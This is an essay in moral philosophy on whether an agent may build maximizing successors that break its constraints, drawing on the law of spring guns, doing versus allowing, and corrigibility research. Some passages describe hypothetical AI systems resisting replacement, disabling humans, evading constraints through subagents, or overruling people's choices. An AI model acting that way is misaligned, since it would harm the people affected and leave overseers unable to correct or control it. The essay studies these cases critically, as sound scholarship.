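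Boonin also argues that the self-defence theory would justify punishing the innocent. For example, it would let the state punish criminals' children along with the criminals if this deterred enough crime to spare five innocent people for every child harmed. Cogley answers that justice lets us shift harm onto a person whose wrongdoing has made some harm inevitable, but doesn't let us shift it onto bystanders to reduce the total. In his analogy, a woman may use a gun to defend herself, but it doesn't follow that she may use it to rob unpleasant people and give their property to more agreeable ones. Seizing boats for flood victims is much closer to the robbery than to self-defence, since the owners didn't cause the flood.

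Writers who disagree about punishment still tend to give arguments that don't justify harming someone who has attacked nobody and agreed to nothing. Nino would let the state harm some people to benefit others only if the people harmed have consented, and he counts a criminal as consenting when he knowingly breaks the law. *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* (Otsuka, 1996) is more permissive than Quinn and argues that the right of self-protection can justify punishing an aggressor just to deter other people.

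### Avoiding the moment of choice

Finkelstein's observation about automatic devices also helps explain why constraints need a principle of non-delegation. The relief agent builds its successor before it has to decide about any particular boat, and afterward it never has to. If constraints applied only when someone takes a boat, an agent could escape all of them by making sure it was absent at the time. The owners would have little protection against an agent that was good at building things.

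Criminal law has a related problem. In *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, Finkelstein and Katz discuss defendants who arrange to commit a crime in conditions that would normally justify or excuse it. For example, a man might provoke a fight so that he can claim self-defence. We are reluctant to accept a manufactured defence. An agent that builds a successor so that it can truthfully say "I seized nothing" has also manufactured its defence.

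The case is clearer still when the successor is the agent itself. If the relief agent turns itself into a maximizer that will seize boats, it comes close to intending to seize them. In discussing nuclear deterrence, the philosopher Gregory Kavka formulated the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. As Finkelstein explains, opponents of deterrence use the principle to argue that if no country may launch a nuclear strike in retaliation, no country may threaten one. Others find this too strict, because a successful threat prevents an attack and nobody has to carry it out. Even if they are right, the relief agent can't appeal to that exception, because it expects to carry out the seizures and gains nothing from them unless it does.

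### Limits that pass to an agent's helpers

AI researchers needed a similar principle when they tried to design machines that people could reliably switch off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists what the goals of an agent with a shutdown button should lead it to do. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should neither prevent nor cause the press. It should also build successors, and subagents that carry out parts of its work, only if they obey the shutdown command too. Otherwise the agent could shut down when told to and leave behind a helper that nobody could stop.

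This requirement applies non-delegation to a single constraint, and it allows maximizing. The agents that Soares and colleagues describe maximize a utility function, and their successors may too, provided that they shut down when the button is pressed. But the requirement is difficult to build in. One proposal in the paper makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, so the agent has no incentive to make its successors shut down when someone does.

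Software companies handle a simpler version of the problem with permissions. According to the early 2026 documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a subagent inherits the permissions of the session that starts it unless the person who configures it chooses a different setting. That exception is consistent with non-delegation, which forbids an agent from giving its helper more authority than the agent itself has but allows a person with that authority to grant it to the helper directly.

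Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also covers Claude's work on other models. The January 2026 version tells Claude to shape them only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions of the people it is working for. Claude should not steer them toward its own views about what training should aim at, or use the work to preserve its own traits. The constitution also says that the authority to approve an action can't expand as one agent passes it to another. These rules limit whose aims a new model may serve and how much authority an agent can pass on, but not how the new model makes decisions, so they don't directly support a ban on maximizers.

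Experimental evidence suggests that people use delegation to get around rules they would otherwise follow. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked participants to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report. Among those who only had to set the machine a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

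In further experiments, participants wrote instructions for either a person or a large language model. The language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than people did. Explicitly forbidding the specific form of cheating made the models comply less often, but usually didn't stop them completely.

The relief agent would also be giving its successor a goal, to maximize aid, and would never have to mention boats. The experiments show that a constraint can lose most of its effect when someone can choose a goal and leave the means to a machine. They can't show that cheating through a machine is wrong, and the participants were people who could feel guilty about cheating, which a relief agent may not be able to do. It would help if a human supervisor also said that the successor must not take boats, but the results suggest that this may not be enough.

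### Which successors the principle forbids

Non-delegation forbids building the original successor or the unconstrained satisficer, because both seize boats, but it permits building the constrained maximizer. The relief agent may do less than the best, but no constraint forbids it to do as much good as it can without seizing boats. Since it may maximize within its constraints, it may build something that does the same.

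So the ban and the non-delegation principle differ on both of these variants, which affects what the agent may build. Suppose the agent's threshold is 70, which it can't reach by doing the relief work itself. The ban leaves only one successor that reaches the threshold, the unconstrained satisficer, which seizes boats. Non-delegation leaves only the constrained maximizer, which delivers 90 and seizes none.

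Non-delegation can even require an agent to build a maximizer. If the relief agent has nothing of its own to lose, it has no option to do less than the best, so it must build the constrained maximizer whenever that is the best successor the principle permits.

Non-delegation is otherwise a good ground for a rule about successors. It has support in the law of spring guns, which judges developed without satisficers in mind. It also leaves the agent free to stay at home, since it forbids building a boat-seizing machine but doesn't require the agent to prevent other people from seizing boats. And it settles cases it wasn't designed for. The relief agent may not train a human volunteer to stop at nothing and send him out to deliver aid, for the same reason that it may not build the successor. If the agent comes across a maximizer that someone else built, it needn't switch the machine off, since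 the machine isn't acting for the agent, but it may not put the machine to work seizing boats.

The constrained maximizer might still take a boat by mistake, perhaps because it wrongly believes that the owner has abandoned the boat. No builder can rule this out, but the law of fences suggests a reasonable standard. According to Bohlen and Burns, a landowner may use a barbed wire fence if it is properly strung and no more dangerous than its purpose requires. He is liable if he strings it so loosely that passing cattle get tangled in it. By the same standard, the relief agent may build the constrained maximizer if it has taken care over the constraints and the remaining risk is small. The standard does not permit an agent to build a successor that it knows will take boats on purpose.

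The published design is harder to fit under the principle. The Brineys set their gun to guard their own house. Someone who publishes instructions for making a spring gun hasn't set one, and a stranger who follows them builds a gun for his own purposes. Likewise, the successor will act for whoever builds it from the relief agent's design, so the agent hasn't delegated anything. If publishing the design is wrong, it must be because the agent has helped bring about the seizures.

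## Are the successor's acts and their results the creator's own?

Another possible ground for the ban is that an agent *owns* what its successor does and brings about, meaning that the agent should be judged morally as if it had done those things itself. If the relief agent builds the successor, the successor's seizures would then count as the relief agent's own, even though the relief agent never touched a boat, and the relief agent's constraint would forbid them directly. Ownership would also explain why constraints on an agent carry over to what it builds, and it might cover the published design, which non-delegation does not.

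### Doing, allowing and enabling

Suppose a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom at the bottom. If John pushed the cart, he *did* harm. If the cart started rolling by itself and John could have stopped it with a rock but didn't, he *allowed* harm. If a rock was already in the cart's path and John took it away, he *enabled* harm. Philosophers who think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it disagree about where enabling belongs.

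Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how the agent is related to the sequence of events that ends in the harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise stop, does harm, while someone who removes an obstacle to it only allows harm. Samuel Rickless agrees. In one of his cases, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, a doctor unplugs a patient from a respirator to save five others who need it. The doctor acts, but seems only to let the first patient die.

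Other cases suggest the opposite. If a firefighter puts out a net for someone jumping from a burning building and the jumper's enemy pulls it away, the enemy seems to kill the jumper. Rickless thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. Jeff McMahan thinks it matters who provided the protection, so a firefighter who moves his own net to catch other people only allows the first jumper to die.

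Rickless makes an exception that bears on the flood case. Suppose an innocent man has a noose around his neck, and someone opens the trapdoor beneath him. The trapdoor was a barrier between the man and his death, but Rickless counts opening it as doing harm, because no threatening sequence was under way until then. Similarly, nobody is going to take the boats until the relief agent builds the successor. By this standard, the agent starts the harmful sequence, unless the successor's own decision to take the boats interrupts it.

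In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether people treat enabling as a separate category. They used the three cart cases and a fourth, in which John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way. Each case had one version in which John knew Tom would be injured and could easily have avoided it, and another in which nobody could have expected John to know. They ran three experiments, each with 240 Americans recruited online. Each participant read one version of one case, so 30 people judged each version in each experiment.

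In the first experiment, participants had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". When John knew about the danger, 83% called the push doing harm and 90% called the failure to place a rock allowing harm. They were more divided about removing the rock, which 63% called doing and 37% called allowing. In the second experiment, participants could also answer "enabling harm". In the third, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

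| What John does | Called enabling, John knew | Called enabling, John didn't know | Compensation, John knew | Compensation, John didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 13% | 53% | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Fails to place a rock | 20% | 17% | 4.27 | 2.63 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 53% | 77% | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Removes a rock | 37% | 63% | 5.87 | 2.50 |

Participants thought that a person who knowingly enabled harm owed about as much as one who knowingly did it, and that a person who unknowingly enabled harm owed about as little as one who unknowingly allowed it. The participants' labels are harder to interpret, because more than half of those who read about the unknowing push called it enabling, while philosophers treat a push as a standard case of doing harm.

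The relief agent knows what its successor will do, so these results suggest that people would hold it responsible for the boats even if it only enabled the seizures. But Barry and colleagues asked who should pay afterwards, not whether John was allowed to act. The experiments also involved a cart, which makes no choices, so they don't show how people judge harm that depends on another agent's choice.

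### Quinn's train

Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that an object's movements can count as a person's own agency. In Quinn's view, people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, whether their own or an object's. Suppose you are on a train, hurrying to save some people from drowning, and you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to arrive in time. Although you haven't moved, Quinn thinks you kill the person, because the train's movement counts as your own agency. If you had let it run for some unrelated reason, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let the person die.

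The relief agent also wants its successor to keep going but, unlike the passenger, may be unable to stop it once it is running. This difference matters less than it seems, because Quinn needs the passenger to be able to stop the train only to explain how sitting still can be killing. The relief agent has already acted by building the successor, and it can kill through that act even if it can't stop the successor, just as an archer who can't call back an arrow still kills the person it hits.

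A qualification in the same paper offers the relief agent a better defence. MacAskill and Mogensen report in *The paralysis argument* (2019) that Quinn exempts harms that are remote from what we do and that we can trace more directly to "the wrongful agency of persons more immediately concerned". The successor may be such a person, but this defence works only if it is a moral agent. A machine with no duties of its own can't act wrongfully, so its maker would be the only agent left to answer for the boats.

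MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that other people's choices make this kind of difference. They imagine an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians and will buy from a competitor if the trader refuses. The trader should refuse, and they think the best explanation is that selling would count as doing harm. Another explanation is that helping a murderer is wrong, even though the murders are still the dictator's acts and not the trader's. The example shows that the dictator's free choice doesn't excuse the trader, but not that everything the dictator does is also the trader's act.

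### If an agent owns everything it makes possible

The simplest argument for ownership is that the boats would still be at their moorings if the relief agent hadn't built the successor. But if an agent owns whatever would have gone differently had it chosen differently, it also owns the aid lost when it idles. Idling leaves the value at 30 when it could have been 60, so 30 units of aid fail to arrive.

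This is close to what Bernard Williams in 1973 called *negative responsibility*, the doctrine that we are just as responsible for what we allow or fail to prevent as for what we do ourselves. In Williams's best-known example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, the captain's subordinate Pedro will kill all twenty. According to negative responsibility, Jim would be as responsible for the twenty deaths if he refused as for the one death if he accepted.

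Negative responsibility leaves no room for options. The relief agent would have to treat idling as equivalent to taking aid away from people who already had it. Even if it did the work itself, it would be responsible for the loss of the 40 units that the successor would have added, so the reason offered for not building the successor would become a reason to build it.

An agent would own far too much even if ownership covered only what it made possible by acting, and not what it allowed by doing nothing. If it repaired a road that both ambulances and thieves used, it would own the thefts the road made possible. If it saved a man from drowning and he robbed a shop a year later, it would own the robbery. It could avoid owning such crimes only by investigating everyone it rescued or by rescuing nobody.

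So defenders of the ban will want to count what an agent's successors do as the agent's own, but not what strangers do. The robbery would then count as the act of the man who commits it. But defenders must also justify this restriction, or it will be as ad hoc as the ban it is meant to support.

Williams argues that if Jim refuses to kill one captive to save the others, it would be misleading to describe him as killing them through Pedro, because Pedro has intentions and projects of his own. Jim didn't give Pedro those projects, whereas the relief agent does give its successor the aim of maximizing aid.

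### Choosing what a successor will want

Ordinary talk about causes follows a similar pattern. According to a passage quoted in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, we confidently say that someone caused a fire only when the fire needed no further human action. If I leave matches on a wall and a stranger uses them to burn down a barn, the stranger's decision breaks the causal chain between me and the fire. One explanation is that I left open what the stranger would do. A designer who selects an agent's *dispositions*, meaning what it will want and how it will choose, leaves much less open, so the agent's later choice carries out the designer's choice instead of replacing it.

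Four cases that Derk Pereboom devised for the debate about free will help to test this explanation. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason selfishly. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything people do. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between the cases and concludes that Plum isn't morally responsible in any of them. Some critics, including Michael McKenna, reply that Plum may be responsible even when the neuroscientists have manipulated him.

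Neither conclusion about Plum's responsibility clears the neuroscientists. If he isn't responsible, they are the obvious people to blame, and if he is, they still arranged the killing. More than one agent can be responsible for the same act, so the relief agent can't excuse itself by showing that its successor is free and responsible.

In an example by Alfred Mele, a goddess called Diana assembles a fertilized egg, atom by atom, in a deterministic world. She makes it because she knows it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will think carefully and decide to perform a certain act. Suppose the act is stealing a boat. Ernie may be as responsible as any other thief, but Diana has also stolen the boat, by creating him to do it. If ordinary parents had happened to conceive an identical egg, Ernie would have made the same decision, but his parents would not have stolen anything.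 They would have contributed as much to his existence as Diana does, without selecting him for what he would do.

The relief agent resembles Diana, because it could build the constrained maximizer and selects a successor that takes boats instead.

Real makers usually have less influence than Diana over what they create, and they own correspondingly less of what it does. If someone programs a drone to tow away every boat in a harbour, the theft is clearly the programmer's own, even though the drone makes decisions along the way. A student, however, already has a character when she meets her teacher and can reject what she learns, so a locksmith who runs an evening class doesn't own the burglaries one of his students later commits. But he does own them if he picked his students for their lack of scruples, drilled them in burglary and sent them home with a list of addresses.

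Parents do far more than teachers to bring a new agent into the world, but they choose few of its dispositions. We may blame them for what their neglected ten-year-old does, but not for a fraud their daughter commits at forty. If they had designed her to commit it, her age would not excuse them.

The founders of a company choose its aims, but the company acts through employees who can refuse orders and directors who can change the aims. If founders set up a firm to swindle pensioners, the swindle is their own act, but if they set up an honest shipping firm and later directors start bribing port officials, the bribery isn't.

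The relief agent's successor has an aim that its maker chose, like the device, but it works out for itself how to pursue that aim, like the company. The maker may not foresee every seizure. But someone who tells an employee to get results by any means can't complain later that he didn't choose the means used, and neither can someone who builds an agent that will use any means. Developers who train an AI system have less control than Diana, because they choose data and rewards and then have to find out what dispositions result. The system's unexpected acts may not all count as their own, but they can be negligent if they release it without checking its dispositions.

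D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, suggests several reasons why an AI system might regard itself as responsible for its later versions or copies, much as a parent is for a child. The system played a decisive and voluntary part in creating them, they consist largely of its material, they may lack its wisdom, and it foresees that people will use them to do serious wrong. The shared material seems the least important of these reasons, since a successor built from unfamiliar code would take the same boats, and the relief agent would have chosen it for the same reason.

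A successor's likeness to its creator matters more when an agent modifies itself. D'Alessandro compares a small change to an AI system with brain surgery that would turn you into a murderous sadist but leave you otherwise much the same. You would probably regard the sadist's crimes as your own and take care to prevent them. So if the relief agent turns itself into a maximizer, it has two reasons to regard the seizures as its own. It chose the new disposition, and it will be the one acting on it.

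### A drive to the supermarket

An agent that counts too many distant effects as harms it has done may end up unable to do anything. MacAskill and Mogensen make this argument against theories that treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, and reasons against harming people as stronger than reasons to benefit them. They begin with a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll them, you gain a dollar. You also save a life if the total is below average, and kill someone otherwise. On the theories they criticize, you shouldn't roll, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone.

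Driving to the supermarket is similar. Your car slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed who is born if it alters the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives. The new people will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others, and so will their descendants. If every harm that follows from your trip counts as something you did, and these harms weigh more than the benefits, you should stay at home and move as little as possible.

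MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd. They think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a demanding duty to improve the far future, which would leave an agent with few options in practice.

The argument depends on counting what people do as your doing merely because they wouldn't have existed without you. If ownership requires selecting an agent's dispositions, the driver doesn't own those accidents, since she didn't select anyone's dispositions. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the similar point that we may blame an arms trader for a murder, but we don't blame every supply chain that made it possible.

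But choosing dispositions can't be the only way to do harm. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician's box containing a machine with millions of parts. Nobody knows how the machine works, but if you press its button, a person in the front row will die. Pressing the button is clearly killing, however complicated the machine is.

Unruh's *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) can explain the difference between the box and the car. It argues that an act must increase somebody's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, for the reason against doing harm to be stronger than the reason against allowing it. The button increases the risk to the person in the front row, and the successor increases the risk to every boat owner in town. As far as anyone can tell, the trip to the supermarket is no more likely to harm any given person in the distant future than to help them.

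D'Alessandro thinks this reply is correct, but it may permit too much. If the person the dice save and the person they kill come from the same crowd, and the two results are equally likely, rolling doesn't increase anyone's risk of death, but many people would still hesitate to roll for a dollar.

### When an AI owns too much

D'Alessandro worries about what a powerful AI system would do if it took arguments of this kind seriously. Everyone who lives suffers some harm, so a system that gives harms much more weight than benefits may conclude that it is wrong to help create people. If it also expects humans to use it to settle other galaxies, creating vast numbers of people, it could disable the humans first to avoid helping them. It would judge harming about 10¹⁰ people now to be better than helping to create 10²³ or more later.

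This reasoning works only if the system tries to minimize the number of wrongs it commits over its lifetime. Some philosophers, including Otsuka, hold that we should violate a few rights now if we would otherwise violate more later. Others think an agent may not commit one violation even to prevent several of its own. The ban's defenders need the second view, because under the first, a relief agent that had already built a successor could seize one boat to stop the successor from seizing twenty.

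A system that treats its successors' acts as its own can also have a reason to resist its developers. D'Alessandro describes a system that refuses an order it considers wrong and expects to be replaced by a very similar system that will obey. If it thinks of the replacement as its future self, or as another agent whose acts it must answer for, it has a reason to prevent being replaced. It has no such reason if an agent must answer only for successors whose dispositions it selects. The developers select the replacement's dispositions, so they are responsible for what it does, however closely it resembles the original.

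### Whose 100 is it?

Ownership applies to good results as well as bad ones, so if the seizures are the relief agent's own, the aid is too. The agent may then credit itself with all 100 units, well above its threshold of 50, so the threshold permits it to build the successor. A threshold of 70 would require it to. Ownership of outcomes, taken alone, therefore supports building.

Refusing to count the successor's results would do more to discourage building a successor. Suppose other rescuers deliver 30 units whatever the relief agent does, and the agent counts only aid that it delivers itself. Doing the work then scores 30, while idling and building both score 0. With a threshold of 20 on this scale, the agent has to do the work itself. But this is a bad way to design a relief agent, because it would also assign no value to calling an ambulance or repairing a bridge for the other rescuers.

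To get a prohibition, we have to add the constraint that the relief agent must not seize boats. Because the successor's seizures are the agent's own, the agent must then not build the successor. Without the constraint, the seizures are just a harm to weigh against the aid.

We can see how the two fit together in a *moderate* theory, on which a constraint doesn't forbid harm absolutely but gives it extra weight. Suppose the boat owners lose 4 units in all, and a harm that an agent does counts k times as much as a benefit of the same size. Compared with doing the work itself, building the original successor adds 40 units of aid, so the theory forbids it if

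4k > 40

which means that k must be above 10. But if the agent could build the constrained maximizer instead, the seizures add only 10 units, and any k above 2.5 is enough to forbid them. Ownership is what lets us multiply the loss by k. If the seizures belonged entirely to somebody else, they would count as only 4, and the original successor would be the best choice in both comparisons.

The same reasoning permits the constrained maximizer, because the relief agent would own 90 units of aid and no seizures. It counts against the unconstrained satisficer, which would seize boats to deliver just 10 units more than the agent could deliver itself. Ownership therefore leads to the same conclusions as non-delegation about both variants, and to different conclusions from the ban.

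This also bears on what the relief agent must do after it has built the original successor. Nathan Hanna discusses a poisoner who put poison in a teapot this morning and still has time to warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. If she can either give the warning or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she must give the warning. But she may not run over an innocent person blocking the road to reach the drinkers, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Letting your own earlier act kill someone seems worse than merely letting someone die, but not as bad as killing someone now.

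By the same reasoning, the relief agent must switch its successor off before the successor reaches the harbour, even if spending the time on other relief work would do more good. But the agent must not seize a boat to reach the switch.

### Builders who follow a design

When the relief agent publishes its design, it chooses the dispositions of every successor that people build from that design without changes, but it doesn't decide that any such successor should exist. Whether the successors' seizures count as the agent's own depends largely on what the builders know.

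If a builder can't tell from the design that the successor will take boats, the builder may follow it in good faith. Then there is no wrongdoer between the relief agent and the boat owners, so Quinn's exemption doesn't apply. The builder acts voluntarily, but so does a person who drinks poisoned tea, and nobody thinks that excuses the poisoner. A relief agent that publishes such a design without a warning is almost as responsible for the seizures as if it had built the successor itself.

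A builder who knows what the successor will do and builds it anyway is more immediately to blame than the relief agent, which has enabled the seizures by supplying the means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry and Øverland hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. We could represent this by counting harm that an agent does three times and harm that it enables twice. Suppose a builder could use either the original design or one for the constrained maximizer, and the original delivers 10 more units of aid but causes the owners a loss of 4. That loss counts as 12 if the relief agent builds the original successor, which outweighs the extra aid, but only as 8 if it publishes the design. On these figures, the agent may publish the design but may not build the successor itself. The number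 of builders makes no difference, because each one adds the same gain and the same loss. Anyone who finds this result too lenient would need to explain why knowingly supplying the means is as bad as using them.

A builder who changes the design takes over part of the designer's role. If the relief agent publishes a design for the constrained maximizer and someone removes the constraints, that person is responsible for the resulting seizures. If the agent publishes only a general method for planning rescues, it is more like a firm in the arms trader's supply chain than like the arms trader.

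Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* argues that an agent can do harm without making any difference to whether the harm occurs. In a simpler case than the relief agent's, Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits across the street, ready to fire if the first one hesitates. The first assassin killed the victim, even though the victim would have died anyway. The same reasoning counts against the excuse if the relief agent says that someone else would soon have published the same design.

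Woollard (2023) also argues that how we apply the distinction between doing and allowing to the designers and users of machines depends partly on conventions not yet settled. If a profession agreed that designers must answer for every faithful copy of their designs, builders and boat owners would come to rely on that, and publishing a design would be closer to building the machine.

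## Does the ban protect other people's freedom to do less than the best?

When the successor in the flood case takes a boat, it also overrules the owner, who had decided to leave the boat at its mooring. People make many such decisions after a flood. Nora, a nurse, has finished a long shift and wants to go home, although a second shift would do more good. If people have options, she may go, but a maximizing successor might stop her. This suggests another ground for the ban:

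1. People may permissibly do less than the best.
2. A maximizer of impartial good treats each such choice as a loss and corrects it when it can.
3. So anyone who releases a powerful maximizer threatens those choices.
4. A theory that values options for its own agent has reason to respect them in other people.

It follows that an agent with options has a reason not to release a maximizer.

Unlike the argument from precaution, this one doesn't depend on the successor's measure being faulty. Suppose the measure covers everything that matters, including Nora's rest. Her evening at home is worth 2 to her, a second shift is worth 5 to her patients, and her resentment at having to stay counts as −1. Locking the hospital doors to keep her there raises the total by 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the successor locks them. If she would resent it much more, the successor would let her go, but only because the total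 would then be negative, and not because it gave any separate weight to the choice being hers.

Some people already assess human choices in roughly this way. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger guesses that a future run by humans would have less than 10% of the value of one optimized for a compromise among reasonable moral theories, and that the compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best future. Together, these guesses imply that leaving people in charge would lose more than 99% of the value of the best future. The post recommends bargaining and political rights for AIs rather than coercion, but a maximizer that accepted the estimate would expect to gain a great deal by overruling people.

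The weakest step is the last one, because it moves from what people may do to how others must treat them.

### Permissions and claims

A *claim* is a right that one person holds against another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. For example, an employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her. An option gives no one else such a duty. If two drivers see the last parking space, each may take it, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. Likewise, Nora's option means she does nothing wrong by going home, but it doesn't follow that someone who keeps her at work does anything wrong.

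Muñoz, in *From Rights to Prerogatives*, gives an example of an option without a claim. Suppose I tell you that you may have my treasure if you can find it. I may still keep it, but I have given up any claim that you let me keep it. There can also be a claim without an option. If we all promise not to stop the members of a sect from feeding their children a harmful herb, the members have a claim against our interference, but what they do is still wrong.

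In everyday speech we don't separate permissions from claims against interference. Edmundson (2010) describes a common suggestion that a moral right to do something combines permission to do it, a claim against interference with doing it, and a claim against interference with not doing it. When we say that Nora has a right to go home, we probably mean all three, which is why step 4 sounds natural. But an argument that starts from her permission has to show that she also has the claims.

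A person's freedom to do less than the best may not give outsiders a reason to protect what he keeps by using it. *What We Owe to Ourselves* quotes a question from the philosopher John Taurek about a case in which either B keeps his arm and C dies, or B loses his arm and C lives. B may choose to keep his arm, but it seems that I may not choose to spare it for him, and Taurek asks why. A natural answer is that B may favour the arm because it is his, which gives me no reason to favour it. But then B's option gives outsiders no reason to protect his arm, and the successor is an outsider to everyone in town. If it would still be wrong to cut off B's arm against his will, something other than his option has to explain why.

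### What options are for

The reasons for having options may also be reasons against interference. Seana Shiffrin argued in 1991 that options make room for moral autonomy. If morality settled what Nora should do every hour, she could be a good person but could not decide what else her life should contain. *The Centrality of One's Own Life* (White 2017) quotes Shiffrin's claim that people in this position can't "exercise their full capacity for choice", because that capacity covers much more than moral decisions.

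Interference, such as a locked door, takes away Nora's evening at least as surely as a duty does. Shiffrin seems to have both interference and duty in mind. Pummer (2025), in *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, quotes her as valuing the ability to choose how one's life unfolds "without fear of interference, guilt, or wrongdoing".

White objects that a moral requirement doesn't make anyone less free. For example, a student who would love to study literature might decide she must become a doctor in a poor rural area, because she can do the most good there. She may find this hard, but White thinks the choice is still her own, since morality constrains her only through her own acceptance of it. White also doesn't think her life must be narrow, because she has to consider what family, religion and privacy are worth to people to work out what morality requires.

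This objection weakens Shiffrin's argument for options but not the argument against interference, because a locked door stops Nora from leaving whether or not she accepts it. Autonomy is therefore a clearer reason to oppose a coercive maximizer than to accept options. That helps the ban's defenders, but it also makes step 1 unnecessary, since someone who believes that Nora ought to work the second shift can still object to locking her in.

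White's own defence of options begins with a person's authority over her own life. Suppose I plan to go to a baseball game on the assumption that you will drive me home afterwards, because by then my need will outweigh your inconvenience. Even if I am right about that, I should have asked you. White argues that if everyone were equally responsible for everyone's wellbeing, our plans would constantly impose on other people in this way, and we would have to give them a say in how we live. To keep authority over our own lives, each of us has to take the main responsibility for our own wellbeing.

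A successor that schedules Nora's second shift without asking her makes the same mistake as the baseball fan. But White assumes that people are entitled to authority over their lives and infers that they may concentrate on their own interests. Step 4 needs the reverse inference, from options to a claim.

*Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) argues that the rationale for letting people decline to sacrifice themselves also requires forbidding others to suppress that choice, even for the overall good. Scheffler, by contrast, justifies that prerogative independently of any such restriction, as Boran explains in *Sur la portée des prérogatives personnelles* (2005).

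Whether the inference works depends on why Nora has her option. If she may go home because the second shift would take too much of her life, that is also a reason not to force her to work it, since forcing her would take just as much. But if she may go home because it would be unfair to blame her for leaving, locking her in doesn't defeat the purpose of the option, since she never leaves and so isn't blamed for leaving. And if she may go home only because one shift does enough good, as on Slote's satisficing theory, the option provides no reason to protect her evening.

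Autonomy also doesn't protect every choice equally. In one of Pummer's cases, you can become a doctor or a musician. Medicine would save many lives and leave you better off overall, but you may still choose music, because the two lives offer such different things. In another, two careers differ for you only in whether you wear red-tinted or green-tinted glasses. You don't care about the colour, but the green-tinted career saves many lives. Pummer thinks you have no significant permission to choose the red-tinted one. So even if autonomy supports a claim against a successor that assigns people's careers, it gives much weaker support to a claim against one that only assigns the colour of their glasses.

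### A right to do wrong

Some philosophers hold that people have claims against interference even when they act wrongly. Brownlee (2020), in *Getting Rights out of Wrongs*, gives the examples of saying mean things, being wasteful and joining xenophobic groups. Jeremy Waldron defended such rights in 1981. According to Muñoz's summary in *The Right to Do Wrong*, Waldron argued that rights wouldn't really protect our autonomy if they covered only harmless choices, such as between chocolate and vanilla ice cream.

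If Waldron is right, the ban's defenders have more than they need, because a claim that protects Nora when she wastes her evening should also protect her when she spends it permissibly. It might even protect a boat owner who ought to lend his boat but refuses. But the familiar examples of a right to do wrong involve rudeness and waste, and few people would say that a man with a spare boat has a claim that nobody borrow it while his neighbours drown. These rights are therefore least secure when a maximizer has the strongest reason to override them.

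*Defending the right to do wrong* (2012) argues that we need some protected choice to do wrong in order to live autonomously and form our own moral character. It answers the objection that rights to do wrong are incoherent, but allows that other objections may limit how often and how strongly autonomy supports them.

Jorgensen (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, replies that autonomy doesn't require a right to do wrong. People can develop their character by choosing among permitted acts, some of which are morally better than others. They can also shape their lives through morally indifferent choices, if the alternatives are varied enough. Jorgensen attributes the intuition that we should leave wrongdoers alone to caution, since wrongly interfering is a more serious risk than wrongly holding back.

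Although Jorgensen criticizes the right to do wrong, this account suits the ban better than Waldron's does. If autonomy depends on a range of permitted acts, some better than others, a maximizer that leaves people only the best act destroys that range. A maximizer would also reject the cautious rule, because it would interfere whenever the expected gain was positive. The argument still needs the premise that people's interest in autonomy is important enough to impose duties on others. Jorgensen works within a theory of rights that includes this premise, but a theory that merely contains options might not.

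### Rights against oneself

Muñoz connects options and claims most closely. Nobody may throw you in front of a runaway trolley to save five people, and you don't have to throw yourself. Muñoz thinks it would be bizarre if these two facts were unrelated, and proposes that both are true because you have rights over your body and belongings against everyone, including yourself. Such a right counts against an act until you consent to it.

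The right restricts other people differently from how it restricts you, because they need your consent, and deciding to do something yourself is a way of consenting to it. Suppose Amanda can save Bert only by crushing her own arm. If she decides to do it, she waives her right and wrongs nobody. If she doesn't, she still has the right and can appeal to it when someone demands to know why she didn't help. She can answer that the arm is hers, much as she could refuse to steal a stranger's kidney because it belongs to the stranger.

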